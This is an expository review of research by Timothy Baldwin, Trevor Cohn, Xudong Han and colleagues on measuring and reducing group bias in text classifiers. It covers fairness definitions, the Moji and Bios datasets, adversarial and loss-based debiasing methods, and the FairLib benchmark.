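# Timothy Baldwin's research on fairness and bias mitigation in language processing models

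## Group fairness in text classifiers and the group's first debiasing method

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as a positive or negative sentiment to a tweet or a profession to a biography. Researchers train classifiers on labelled examples, and the trained classifiers often work better for some people's writing than for others'. From 2018, Timothy Baldwin, Trevor Cohn, Xudong Han and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed methods to reduce these differences, and later a software library, FairLib, to compare the methods. Baldwin has since turned to testing the safety of large language models.

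Baldwin joined Melbourne in 2004 and left in 2022 for Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, as associate provost and acting chair of a new language processing department (MBZUAI, *NLP “dream team” on the agenda*, 2022). Cohn worked in the same school at Melbourne, where Han was a student. It is unclear whether Baldwin is still provost of MBZUAI, a post to which the university had appointed Baldwin (MBZUAI, 2024). MBZUAI's *Office of the Provost* page still gave Baldwin that title in late July 2026, but its profile page, *Timothy Baldwin*, lists only the positions of professor of natural language processing, Melbourne Laureate Professor, and chief scientist of LibrAI, an AI safety start-up.

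*Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018), the group's first paper on the subject, gives two reasons why a classifier might work better for some people than for others. The first is that training collections never represent everyone, and models do better on text from the groups that the collections favour (middle-aged white men, in the paper's example). The second is that models learn traits of the author that happen to correlate with the right answer. If one cheerful person wrote many of the reviews in a training set, a model can predict good ratings by recognising that person's style, but this doesn't work on reviews by other people.

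### What counts as fair

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, that defines groups a model should not treat differently. Different treatment can be defined in several ways, and these definitions conflict.

Demographic parity, the simplest fairness criterion, requires that each group receive a given prediction at the same rate, whatever the true labels. If a bank approves 30% of the loan applications from one group, it must approve 30% from the other.

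*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses a hiring example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan to show what demographic parity can miss. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group are qualified. The employer reads the first group's applications carefully and hires the 50 qualified people, but picks 50 people from the second group at random, of whom on average 25 are qualified. Both acceptance rates are 50%, so demographic parity holds. But every qualified applicant in the first group was hired, while on average only half of those in the second were.

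Demographic parity is also flawed because a classifier that makes no mistakes will violate it if the groups differ in how often a label applies.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two alternatives in 2016 that take the true label into account. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label, predictions do not depend on the group. Equal opportunity asks for this only in the advantaged class, such as the people who should get the loan. The careful-and-careless employer fails both, since qualified people succeed at 100% in one group and 50% in the other. (There is a further criterion, sufficiency, which starts from the prediction: among the people a model labels as qualified, the same share should turn out to be qualified in every group. Han and colleagues mention it and leave it aside.)

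The Melbourne group uses "equal opportunity" more broadly than Hardt did. Sentiment analysis and profession labelling have no obvious advantaged class, so the group requires that, for every class, people with that true label be classified correctly at the same rate across demographic groups. Han and colleagues point out that this makes equal opportunity equivalent to equalized odds. With two classes, the equivalence is exact, because a model that doesn't label a happy tweet happy must label it sad, so equal rates of correct answers also mean equal rates of errors. With 28 classes, the equivalence depends on reading the requirement as full independence between prediction and demographic group within each true class. Equal rates of correct answers alone would allow a model to mistake female surgeons for nurses and male surgeons for physicians, as long as it misclassified both at the same rate.

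### Two datasets and a gap worked by hand

Most of the group's experiments use two datasets, Moji and Bios. Moji consists of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected. Each tweet has a sentiment label, happy or sad, based on an emoji that was removed from the text. It also has a "race" label, based on whether its language resembles African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). This label records dialect, and nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what race they were. Han and colleagues state that they use only self-identified attributes, which is hard to reconcile with their use of this label.

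The training set of 100,000 tweets is deliberately skewed: 40% are happy AAE tweets, 10% happy SAE, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad SAE. Happy and sad tweets are equally common overall, as are the two dialects. But a classifier that labelled all AAE tweets happy and all SAE tweets sad would be right on 80% of the training data. On the test data, which are balanced across the four combinations, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

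Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains online biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Han and colleagues' copy has about 396,000 biographies. The gender skew comes from the biographies themselves, with women making up 87% of the nurses and men 90% of the surgeons. Some experiments combine gender with economic status, inferred from the country named in a biography's first sentence, to form four groups. Only 28% of the biographies have labels for both gender and economic status.

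To score a classifier on either dataset, the group starts from the true positive rate (TPR), the share of examples of a class that the model assigns to that class. Han and colleagues compute it for each class and each group, then combine the differences in two steps:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = \sum_{g} \left|\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_y\right| \qquad \mathrm{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y} \mathrm{GAP}_y^2}$$

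Here $y$ is a class, $g$ is a group, $|Y|$ is the number of classes, and $\mathrm{TPR}_y$ is the true positive rate for everyone in the class. With two groups, the first step gives the difference between their true positive rates, because the overall rate lies between them. The second step takes the root mean square over classes, and the fairness score is one minus the result.

A hypothetical classifier for Moji might recognise 90% of happy AAE tweets and 60% of happy SAE tweets, a gap of 0.30. For sad tweets the rates might be 50% and 90%, a gap of 0.40. The squared gaps are 0.09 and 0.16, their mean is 0.125, and the square root of that is about 0.35. Subtracting this from 1 gives a fairness score of about 0.65. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy would be 72.5%. The model that Han and colleagues trained on Moji with no correction had similar scores, 72.3% for accuracy and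 61.2% for fairness.

Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several moderate ones. Gaps of zero and 0.70 have the same plain average as the two above, but their root mean square is about 0.49.

All classes also count equally, however rare they are. In Bios, the training biographies with both gender and economic labels include 21,715 professors but only 221 rappers, about 22 of them women. The test set is less than half the size of the training set, so it probably has fewer than ten female rappers, and misclassifying one would then change that group's rate by more than ten percentage points. Papers also differ in how they compute the gap, so their fairness scores may not be comparable.

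### Training against a discriminator

The 2018 paper predates all of this. Li and colleagues were as concerned with privacy as with fairness, and they did not measure a TPR gap. They worried that if a phone sent a processed version of a message to a server, someone could infer the sender's age or sex from it. Their method was designed to remove such information from the processed version, which they hoped would also stop the classifier from relying on it.

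The model has three parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$. A classifier predicts the task label from $h$. A discriminator, a small network with one hidden layer, tries to guess the protected attribute from the same $h$. Training a classifier to do its task while making the discriminator fail is called adversarial debiasing, and the objective for one training example is

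$$\min_{\theta_M}\,\max_{\theta_D}\; \mathcal{X}(\hat{y}, y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{X}(\hat{b}, b)$$

where $y$ is the true task label, $b$ the true protected attribute, and the hats mark the model's guesses. $\mathcal{X}$ is cross entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. $\theta_M$ stands for the parameters of the encoder and classifier, $\theta_D$ for those of the discriminator.

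The discriminator's parameters affect only the second term. Because that term has a minus sign, maximising the expression means making the discriminator's loss small, which requires guessing the attribute well. The encoder's parameters are trained to minimise the expression, which means a small task loss and a large discriminator loss. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the discriminator loss has relative to the task loss.

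One pass of ordinary training can do both using gradient reversal, which Li and colleagues took from Ganin and colleagues (2016). Neural networks learn by computing gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, working backwards from the output to the input. The discriminator's parameters are updated as usual, but the software flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient at $h$ before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder changes in a way that makes the discriminator worse. To protect several attributes, one adds a discriminator for each, with its own $\lambda$.

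The method needs the protected attribute only for the training texts, because the classifier later runs without the discriminator. The discriminator receives only $h$, not the true task label, so perfect success would make predictions independent of the protected attribute, which is demographic parity. Baldwin's group returned to the mismatch between this and equal opportunity in later work.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They used 600 sentences from the review site Trustpilot, with the age and sex of each author, and pre-trained the tagger on a larger collection of web text. With the discriminators, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.3% for authors over 45 and from 89.9% to 92.0% for those under 35, so the gap fell from 1.5 points to 0.3. The gap by sex fell from 0.2 points to 0.1.

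The age gap closed because the worse-served group improved more, which is a good sign, since a method can also close a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversarial term acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from memorising quirks of the training data. But 600 sentences is very little text, and the paper gives no error bars, so a change of about one point in the gap is weak evidence.

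The effect was larger on text unlike anything in training. On a collection of African-American Vernacular English, the tagger's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 80.5% on song lyrics, from 81.4% to 85.8% on subtitles and from 59.9% to 65.4% on tweets. The reported average rose from 71.7% to 77.0%, though the three later scores average 77.2%. The discriminators had been trained on age and sex, with no information about race or dialect, so these gains fit the idea that the method discourages shortcuts in general. They don't measure a gap between groups, because the collection had no labels for age or sex and no matching set of standard English for comparison.

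In the second experiment, models predicted the star ratings of Trustpilot reviews, using 10,000 English-language reviews from each of five countries. The experiment tested how well the discriminators could still predict the author's attributes on test data. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and the first column shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common value.

| Attribute | Most common value | No protection | Protecting this attribute only | Protecting all three |
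|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 57.8 | 65.3 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Sex | 62.3 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| Location | 20.0 | 53.4 | 22.1 | 28.1 |

Location, which had been easy to guess, became nearly impossible to guess, but age was harder to hide. The F1 score for the rating predictions (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) barely changed, from 40.1% without protection to 40.2% with all three discriminators. This may be partly because Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to just 0.001 throughout. Han and colleagues later searched values from 0.001 to 1,000.

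### Whether the attribute was really gone

That table has a problem because its test results come from the same discriminator that the encoder was trained to defeat. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, objected that using a single adversary for both training and testing risks overestimating privacy. The information might still be in $h$, in a form that this discriminator can no longer use but a new one might.

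Coavoux and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they trained the main model, froze it, and then trained a new attacker from scratch on the frozen representations. They tried a defence much like Li's on Trustpilot reviews from five countries. When the model had only the text to work from, the defence cut the new attacker's average accuracy on age and sex by one percentage point at most, and in the French data the attacker did slightly better with the defence than without it. The corresponding fall in Li's table, with all three attributes protected, is about four points. This difference is consistent with the objection, but it cannot show how much Li's figures overstate the protection, because the two studies used different networks and different mixes of reviews, and even without the defence Coavoux's attackers were never much more accurate than always guessing the most common value.

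Even a new attacker gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover, as Coavoux and colleagues say of their own results. Li and colleagues likewise claimed no formal guarantee of privacy. The group's later papers measure this "leakage" with newly trained classifiers. The objection does not apply to the tagging results, which measure the tagger's accuracy without using the discriminator.

Coavoux and colleagues also found a drawback that Li and colleagues had not. On one set of news articles, where the private information was which well-known people a text mentioned, the same kind of defence lowered both the attacker's score and the accuracy of topic classification by 14.5 points. They attributed this to a strong correlation between the topics and the names, so that removing information about one removes much of the information about the other. Moji's training data has a similar correlation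 built in, with dialect predicting sentiment four times out of five.

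## Training classifiers for equal opportunity

One way to remove information that a single discriminator misses but a new attacker could find is to train the encoder against several discriminators at once. Elazar and Goldberg tried this in 2018, starting each discriminator from different random values, but newly trained attackers could usually still recover the protected attribute. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) argued that such discriminators are too alike. Because they have the same architecture and inputs, they tend to learn the same features, so using three is little better than using one.

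Their method adds a penalty for this overlap. Each discriminator first turns the hidden representation $h$ into an internal representation of its own, from which it guesses the attribute. The penalty compares these for every pair of discriminators:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\| h_{A_i}^{\top} h_{A_j} \right\|_F^2$$

Here $h_{A_i}$ is the internal representation of discriminator $i$, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squares of all entries. The sum is zero when the representations are orthogonal, which loosely means that no feature of one repeats a feature of another. The encoder then has to remove several different traces of the attribute to prevent all the discriminators from predicting it. If $\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is too large, the discriminators become orthogonal but predict the attribute less accurately.

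Han and colleagues tested this on Moji, the tweet dataset in which dialect predicts sentiment, using three discriminators and ten runs. The TPR gap fell from 31.8 points to 8.4 for one class and from 48.4 to 24.7 for the other, while accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%. Accuracy can rise because dialect does not predict sentiment in the balanced test data.

A single discriminator achieved most of this, with gaps of 13.0 and 28.6 and an accuracy of 74.3%. The root mean square of the two average gaps is about 41 points with no debiasing, 22 with one discriminator, 24 with three ordinary ones and 18 with three diverse ones. The gain from diversity is small but probably real, since in each class the difference from a single discriminator is about three times its standard error.

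### Fair outputs from a revealing representation

The same experiment measured leakage by training a new linear classifier to predict the dialect label. Using the hidden layer, the classifier was 85.6% accurate without debiasing and 84.5% accurate with the diverse discriminators, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the model's output, its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 61.1%. Han and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried gives meaningful privacy. They attributed this partly to DeepMoji, the pretrained network that first processes the tweets. They kept DeepMoji frozen and trained only the layers on top, and a classifier can predict dialect from DeepMoji's own representations with 92% accuracy.

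The final step of the classifier only computes weighted sums of the numbers in $h$, and it can leave out much of the information they contain. This is how the gaps could shrink so much while the hidden layer revealed nearly as much as before. Suppose $h$ had just two numbers, one tracking sentiment and the other dialect, and the classifier gave the second a weight of zero. An attacker could still read the dialect from $h$ perfectly, but dialect would have no effect on the predictions.

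Hiding the group guarantees only demographic parity, not equal opportunity. The employer who hired at random from one group also satisfied demographic parity.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested eight models to see whether low leakage from the hidden layer (representational fairness) goes with a small TPR gap (empirical fairness). One model, Gate, receives the protected attribute as an input, so its leakage is 100% by design. Its fairness score was still 90.1% on Moji, against 61.2% with no debiasing, and 90.4% on Bios grouped by gender, against 85.1%.

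The other model uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same task label and mixes those of different groups. On Bios it cut leakage from 98.0% to 76.3%, but its fairness score was 84.3%, slightly lower than with no debiasing. On Moji it cut leakage to 54.2%, close to chance, and raised fairness to 88.1%, still below Gate's score.

Shen and colleagues also report correlations between the two kinds of fairness, 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Shen and colleagues calculated them from 20,000 random points for each of five families of methods, drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to five runs of each method. The random points add no information beyond the original runs. The correlations also depend on which methods one includes, and Gate has maximal leakage by construction. But Gate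 and the contrastive model are enough to show that neither kind of fairness can substitute for the other.

The results also depend on the choice of attacker. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method by Ravfogel and colleagues, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to find the attribute and deletes the direction it used. A linear attacker recovered dialect from INLP's representations 66.6% of the time in the 2021 experiment, while a neural network attacker did so 86.7% of the time in the 2022 experiment.

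Later work on language models supports distinguishing the two ideas. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argued that a model's stereotyped associations can be independent of whether it performs equally well for different groups. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every distribution of data. A representation debiased on one collection of texts is therefore not guaranteed to give demographic parity on another.

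### Giving the discriminator the true label

An ordinary discriminator pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, which can conflict with equal opportunity, as in Moji. Suppose $h$ contained only the sentiment of a tweet. A classifier that used only sentiment would treat both dialects alike. But because the training data is skewed, the discriminator could still guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time, so gradient reversal would push the encoder to remove the sentiment. It stops pushing only when $h$ is independent of dialect overall.

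If the discriminator also receives the true label, the sentiment in $h$ doesn't help it predict dialect any further, so the encoder only has to remove information that reveals dialect among tweets with the same sentiment. The target changes from $h \perp g$ to $h \perp g \mid y$, where $g$ is the protected attribute, $y$ is the true label and $\perp$ means "is independent of". If $h$ meets this target, any prediction computed from it is also independent of the group within each class, as equal opportunity requires.

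The "augmented discriminator" that Han and colleagues introduced in 2022 puts an extra layer between the encoder and the discriminator:

$$h^a = h^s + \sum_{j} y_j\, h'_j$$

The layer applies one transformation to $h$ that all classes share, giving $h^s$, and a separate one for each class $j$, giving $h'_j$. Since $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the sum $h^a$ for a nurse's biography is the shared projection plus the nurse projection. The discriminator predicts the attribute from $h^a$. The shared projection lets it use what all professions have in common, which should help with rare ones. The trained classifier runs without the layer or the discriminator, so it does not need the true label.

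Han and colleagues compared methods by training each with many settings, using development data to pick the fairest model that lost no more than 5% in accuracy, and scoring that model on test data. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percent. Bios has four groups here, combining gender with wealth, and its fairness scores are much lower than the gender-only scores above, partly because the gap sums differences over more groups.

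| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| One discriminator | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| One larger discriminator | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 92.0 ± 3.1 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 62.1 ± 1.3 |
| Diverse discriminators | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 94.7 ± 1.4 | 78.1 ± 1.4 | 62.6 ± 1.9 |
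| Augmented discriminator | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |
| One discriminator per class | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 95.3 ± 3.3 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 65.5 ± 4.6 |

The augmented discriminator raised fairness over the ordinary one by 2.3 points on Moji and 1.7 on Bios. With only five runs and large standard deviations, each difference is only a little more than one standard error, so either could easily be due to chance.

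The ordinary discriminator's accuracy on Moji, 68.1% with a deviation of 10.1, is almost exactly what five runs would give if one fell to 50% and the other four reached about 72.6%. A model that labels every tweet happy has 50% accuracy and a perfect fairness score, because it recognises all the happy tweets and none of the sad ones in both dialects. If one run did fail this way, it inflated the ordinary discriminator's average fairness. The augmented discriminator would then be about four points fairer than the four good runs, but about two points less accurate. Its steadier accuracy on Moji is therefore better supported than its gain in fairness.

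The extra layer raises the discriminator's parameter count from about 181,000 to 542,000 on Moji and 5.1 million on Bios, so Han and colleagues checked whether the gain came only from size. An ordinary discriminator with even more parameters was no fairer than the small one, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But on Moji, this larger discriminator was two points more accurate than the augmented one and balanced accuracy and fairness better. Its distance to the optimum (DTO), the straight-line distance from a model's accuracy and fairness to 100% on both, was 28.7, compared with 30.1 for the augmented discriminator.

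Training a separate discriminator for each class is the simplest way to take the label into account. On Bios, this gave the highest fairness in the table, 65.5%, with the same accuracy as the augmented discriminator. Han and colleagues prefer the augmented version because its DTO is about one point better on average across both datasets and allowances of 5% and 10%. That average depends on Moji, where the separate discriminators had the same erratic accuracy as the single one. Simply appending the label to $h$ worked worse, with a fairness of 59.9% on Bios.

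The diverse discriminators, which never receive the label, did about as well, which also fits poorly with the theory. Han and colleagues note that the trade-off curves of the two methods almost overlap. Shen and colleagues had similarly mixed results with their contrastive loss. The version that mixes groups within each class scored 84.1% for fairness on Moji, against 88.1% for the version that ignores the label. On Bios, it scored 85.2% against 84.3%. The argument for conditioning on the label is sound, but these experiments give it little support.

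### Penalising differences in loss

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, dropped the discriminator and put the fairness criterion into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \sum_{y} \sum_{g} \left| \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y,g} - \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y} \right|$$

$\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the average cross entropy over a batch of training texts, $\mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y,g}$ is the average over texts of class $y$ from group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y}$ is the average over all texts of class $y$. The second term resembles the TPR gap, with losses in place of true positive rates. Those rates are no use for training because they count right and wrong answers, so they don't change smoothly with the model's parameters.

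For a text whose true class is $y$, cross entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Averaged over a group, this is roughly $-\log \mathrm{TPR}$, if the model's probabilities are a fair guide to how often it is right. The difference between two groups is then

$$\left| \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y,0} - \mathcal{L}_{ce}^{y,1} \right| \approx \left| \log \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{0,y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{1,y}} \right|$$

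which is zero exactly when the two rates are equal.

The approximation can fail because the loss depends on how confident the model is and the TPR doesn't. For example, a two-class model might give the true class a probability of 0.6 for every text from one group. For the other group, it might give 0.9 for half of the texts and 0.4 for the rest. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, so the penalty is zero, but the model classifies all of the first group's texts correctly and only half of the second's.

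On Moji, the method cut the gap in true positive rate from 40.2 to 10.8 points and raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.0%. The best competing method, which gives more weight to rare combinations of group and class, had a gap of 14.7 points and an accuracy of 76.2%. On Bios, with gender as the only attribute, the method cut the gap from 16.7 to 12.8 points, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 81.5%.

Three other methods had smaller gaps on Bios than Shen and colleagues' method. Reweighting reached 8.6, and discarding texts from the larger group in each class reached 9.2, but both lowered accuracy by several points. FairBatch, a method by Roh and colleagues that adjusts how often each group's texts appear during training, did better on both measures, with a gap of 10.8 and an accuracy of 81.8%. Shen and colleagues attribute this result to the rare professions. When they kept only the eight most common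 professions and trained on little data, FairBatch failed to learn a decent model, but their method still worked.

They also compared their method with the diverse discriminators, which had a gap of 30.6 on Moji. This comparison means little because they acknowledge that adversarial training does better with more tuning, and the same approach had a gap of 9.6 in their other 2022 paper.

With two groups, the penalty adds $\lambda$ to the weight of the group with the higher loss in each class and subtracts $\lambda$ from the weight of the other. Without the penalty, a group's weight is its share of the batch, which in Bios is tiny for most combinations of profession and gender. If $\lambda$ is larger than the lower-loss group's share, that group's weight becomes negative, and training makes the model worse for it.

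Shen and colleagues tried the two halves of the method separately, though they didn't test for this directly. On Bios, only raising the weight of the worse-served group gave a gap of 9.0, smaller than the full method's 12.8, with 80.0% accuracy. Only lowering the weight of the better-served group gave a gap of 19.2, which is worse than no debiasing, and accuracy fell to 76.7%. Shen and colleagues conclude that their method works best in its original form. That is true of the gap on Moji, but on Bios, only raising the worse-served group's weight seems preferable if losing 1.5 points of accuracy is acceptable.

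### Working with few protected labels, or none

All these methods need to know which group each training text belongs to. Privacy rules often make this information hard to obtain, and few users disclose it publicly. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, pointed out that the classifier can learn from every text with a task label, while the discriminator learns only from those with a protected label. Han and colleagues relied on this in the four-group Bios experiments, where most biographies lack at least one of the two protected labels.

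On Moji, hiding 90% of the protected labels did not visibly change the trade-off between accuracy and the TPR gap. With 1% of the labels, about 1,000 tweets, debiasing still worked but reduced accuracy more. On a hate speech dataset labelled with author age, even 0.1% of the labels gave results close to those from using all of them.

That last figure is surprising because 0.1% of the 31,000 training tweets is about 31, which seems too few for a discriminator to learn much about age. Perhaps the adversarial term mostly acts as a regulariser there, as Li and colleagues suspected in 2018. The experiments also hid protected labels only in the training data. Han and colleagues still needed these labels in the development data, which has about 6,700 tweets for hate speech, to measure the TPR gaps they used to choose the strength of the adversarial term.

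They also tried using labels from other datasets. A discriminator trained on race labels from the hate speech data reduced the gap on Moji, in some models by about half with little loss of accuracy, though overall the trade-off was worse than with 1% of Moji's own labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they used the ages of 156,500 reviewers, and the gain was negligible. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from 1.74 points to 1.57 at best, on 600 test sentences.

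Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Everybody Needs Good Neighbours*, trained classifiers without protected labels. Their method finds neighbourhoods of similar examples that a model fits well or badly, and uses them as stand-ins for demographic groups. An existing debiasing method then evens out performance between them. Across five datasets of text and structured data, the stand-in labels correlated with the real demographic ones, and the method beat other approaches that use no protected labels and was competitive with some that do. The method assumes that a model's failures cluster by demographic group. If the model fails on sarcastic tweets from every group, for example, the method may improve performance on those tweets without narrowing the gap between groups.

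More recently, *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) also drew on the model's own successes and failures. It attached a small network to each layer of the encoder to predict, without seeing the true label, whether the classifier would get a text right. Yin, Wang and Ling reasoned that if such a network could confidently predict success, the text probably contained a shortcut. They flagged these texts, along with those the classifier got wrong, and used gradient reversal so that discriminators could not tell flagged texts from the rest.

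Yin and colleagues tested this on the same sources of tweets and biographies. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the TPR gap on the tweets fell from 24.3 to 13.7 points and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 13.5 to 10.1 points and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. INLP, which used the protected labels, reduced the gaps only to 19.8 and 13.1 points. They also chose their final model without protected labels, by training for as long as accuracy stayed within 2% of its best value.

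Yin and colleagues extend the Melbourne group's adversarial approach but don't test it. They cite the diverse and decoupled discriminators without running either as a baseline. They also fine-tuned the whole encoder, which the Melbourne experiments on these two datasets kept frozen.

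## FairLib and the problem of comparing debiasing methods

A debiasing method can score very differently from one paper to the next, because each team chooses its own baselines, settings and way of picking a final model. To address this, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) built FairLib, an open-source Python library that trains and scores many methods in the same way.

FairLib has four modules. The data module loads datasets (including Moji, Bios, images, and records of income and criminal reoffending) and can rebalance them before training. The model module contains the classifier, which works with thousands of pretrained models, and the debiasing methods that act during or after training. The evaluation module counts each group's right and wrong answers in each class and computes fairness measures from these counts. The analysis module compares the settings of each method, selects one, and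 produces tables and plots.

FairLib includes 14 debiasing methods. Four change the data before training. Eight change the training itself, including the discriminators, FairBatch, the contrastive loss and the loss-difference method. Two, including INLP, adjust a trained model. Users can combine methods, for example by balancing the data, training against a discriminator and then applying INLP. Eight of the 14 come from the Melbourne group, so FairLib's benchmark partly tests the group's own work.

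Two older libraries, AI Fairness 360 (2018) and Fairlearn (2020), have similar aims. Han and colleagues mainly objected that both depend on scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, which makes them a poor fit for the neural networks used in most language processing. In 2022 Fairlearn had only four debiasing algorithms, and AI Fairness 360 could compare methods on only one measure at a time.

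FairLib seems to have had no new release since 2022. In early 2025, Safety CLI's *Fairlib* page, part of a database of security problems in Python packages, still listed version 0.1.0, from 26 November 2022, as the latest. In the preprint *fairlib*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) had promised to keep adding new methods. Some work may have continued, however. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, now lists the code under LibrAI, the start-up where Baldwin is chief scientist. The installation notes there specify Python 3.8, while those on PyPI, the site that distributes the package, specify 3.7, so someone has probably edited the documentation since the release.

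### Balanced training

The simplest methods in FairLib change only how much each training example counts. In ordinary training, a group's influence within a class depends on how many examples it has. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, proposed giving every group in a class the same influence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y} \frac{n_y}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g} \mathcal{L}_{y,g}$$

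Here $n_y$ is the number of examples of class $y$, $n$ is the total number of examples, $|G|$ is the number of groups, and $\mathcal{L}_{y,g}$ is the average loss for group $g$ in class $y$. In Moji, this replaces the 40% and 10% shares of happy AAE and happy SAE tweets with weights of 25% each, so each happy SAE tweet is weighted by 2.5 and each happy AAE tweet by 0.625. This stops the larger group from dominating, but the true positive rates can still differ if one group's texts are harder to classify.

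Researchers can also balance the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones, but on Bios this left only 37,000 of 257,000 biographies. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, explain that the procedure also preserves each profession's share of the data, which makes it very wasteful. The training set has 2,567 dietitians, of whom 183 are men, so a balanced set can include at most 366 dietitians, or 14%. Every other profession must then be cut to 14% too. By their counts, balancing each profession separately would have kept about 192,000 biographies.

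Discarding examples still worked better than reweighting them. Discarding gave 79.4% accuracy and a TPR gap of 9.7 points, while reweighting gave 75.7% and 13.9 points. Without debiasing, accuracy was 82.3% and the gap was 16.0 points. Shen and colleagues cite as a likely reason that resampling works better than reweighting when a model learns from small random batches, even though the two methods are statistically equivalent.

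Balancing men and women across the whole dataset, rather than within each profession, barely changed the gap (15.6 points), because the dataset already had roughly equal numbers of each.

Balanced training is also fast. On Moji, ordinary training took 35 seconds and balanced training slightly less, but the diverse discriminators took 109 times as long, or more than an hour.

*Balancing out Bias* also tested Gate, the model that takes the protected attribute as an input. On its own, Gate was much worse than no debiasing on Moji, with a gap of 65.2 points against 31.0, because knowing the dialect makes it easier to exploit the skew in the training data. With balanced training, the gap was 13.8. (Gate's fairness score of 90.1% in the later leakage experiment therefore probably depended on balanced data or some other correction.)

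Another version of Gate, which mixes the parts of the network that specialise in each dialect, reached a gap of 7.1 points with 73.5% accuracy. Oddly, the best mixture processed one dialect's tweets almost entirely with the part trained on the other dialect. This version must still be given the dialect of every new tweet.

### The benchmark

*Balancing out Bias* introduced DTO to rank methods when one is more accurate and another is fairer. FairLib computes it as

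$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{(100 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (100 - \text{fairness})^2}$$

with both scores in percent. Without debiasing, the Moji classifier has an accuracy of 72.30 and a fairness score of 61.19. It falls short by 27.70 and 38.81 points, and the square root of 27.70² + 38.81² is 47.68.

The table gives FairLib's results, averaged over five runs, except for INLP, which was run once. Gender is the only protected attribute for Bios here. The scores are the same in the preprint and the published paper.

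| Method | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Moji DTO | Bios accuracy | Bios fairness | Bios DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.30 | 61.19 | 47.68 | 82.25 | 85.11 | 23.17 |
| Balanced training | 75.39 | 87.75 | 27.49 | 83.83 | 90.54 | 18.73 |
| One discriminator | 75.64 | 89.33 | 26.59 | 81.66 | 90.74 | 20.54 |
| Diverse discriminators | 75.55 | 90.40 | 26.27 | 81.85 | 90.64 | 20.42 |
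| Augmented diverse discriminators | 75.02 | 90.87 | 26.60 | 81.91 | 88.96 | 21.19 |
| FairBatch | 75.06 | 90.55 | 26.67 | 82.24 | 89.50 | 20.63 |
| Contrastive loss | 75.73 | 87.82 | 27.15 | 82.06 | 84.27 | 23.86 |
| Loss differences | 75.28 | 89.23 | 26.97 | 81.78 | 88.87 | 21.35 |
| INLP | 73.34 | 85.60 | 30.30 | 82.30 | 88.62 | 21.04 |

On Moji, every method except INLP is within 1.3 points of the best DTO, and the accuracy of most methods varies by about half a point between runs. Giving the diverse discriminators the true label does not improve the DTO there (26.60 against 26.27), even though an ordinary discriminator's training objective conflicts most clearly with equal opportunity on Moji. On Bios, adding the label makes the DTO slightly worse.

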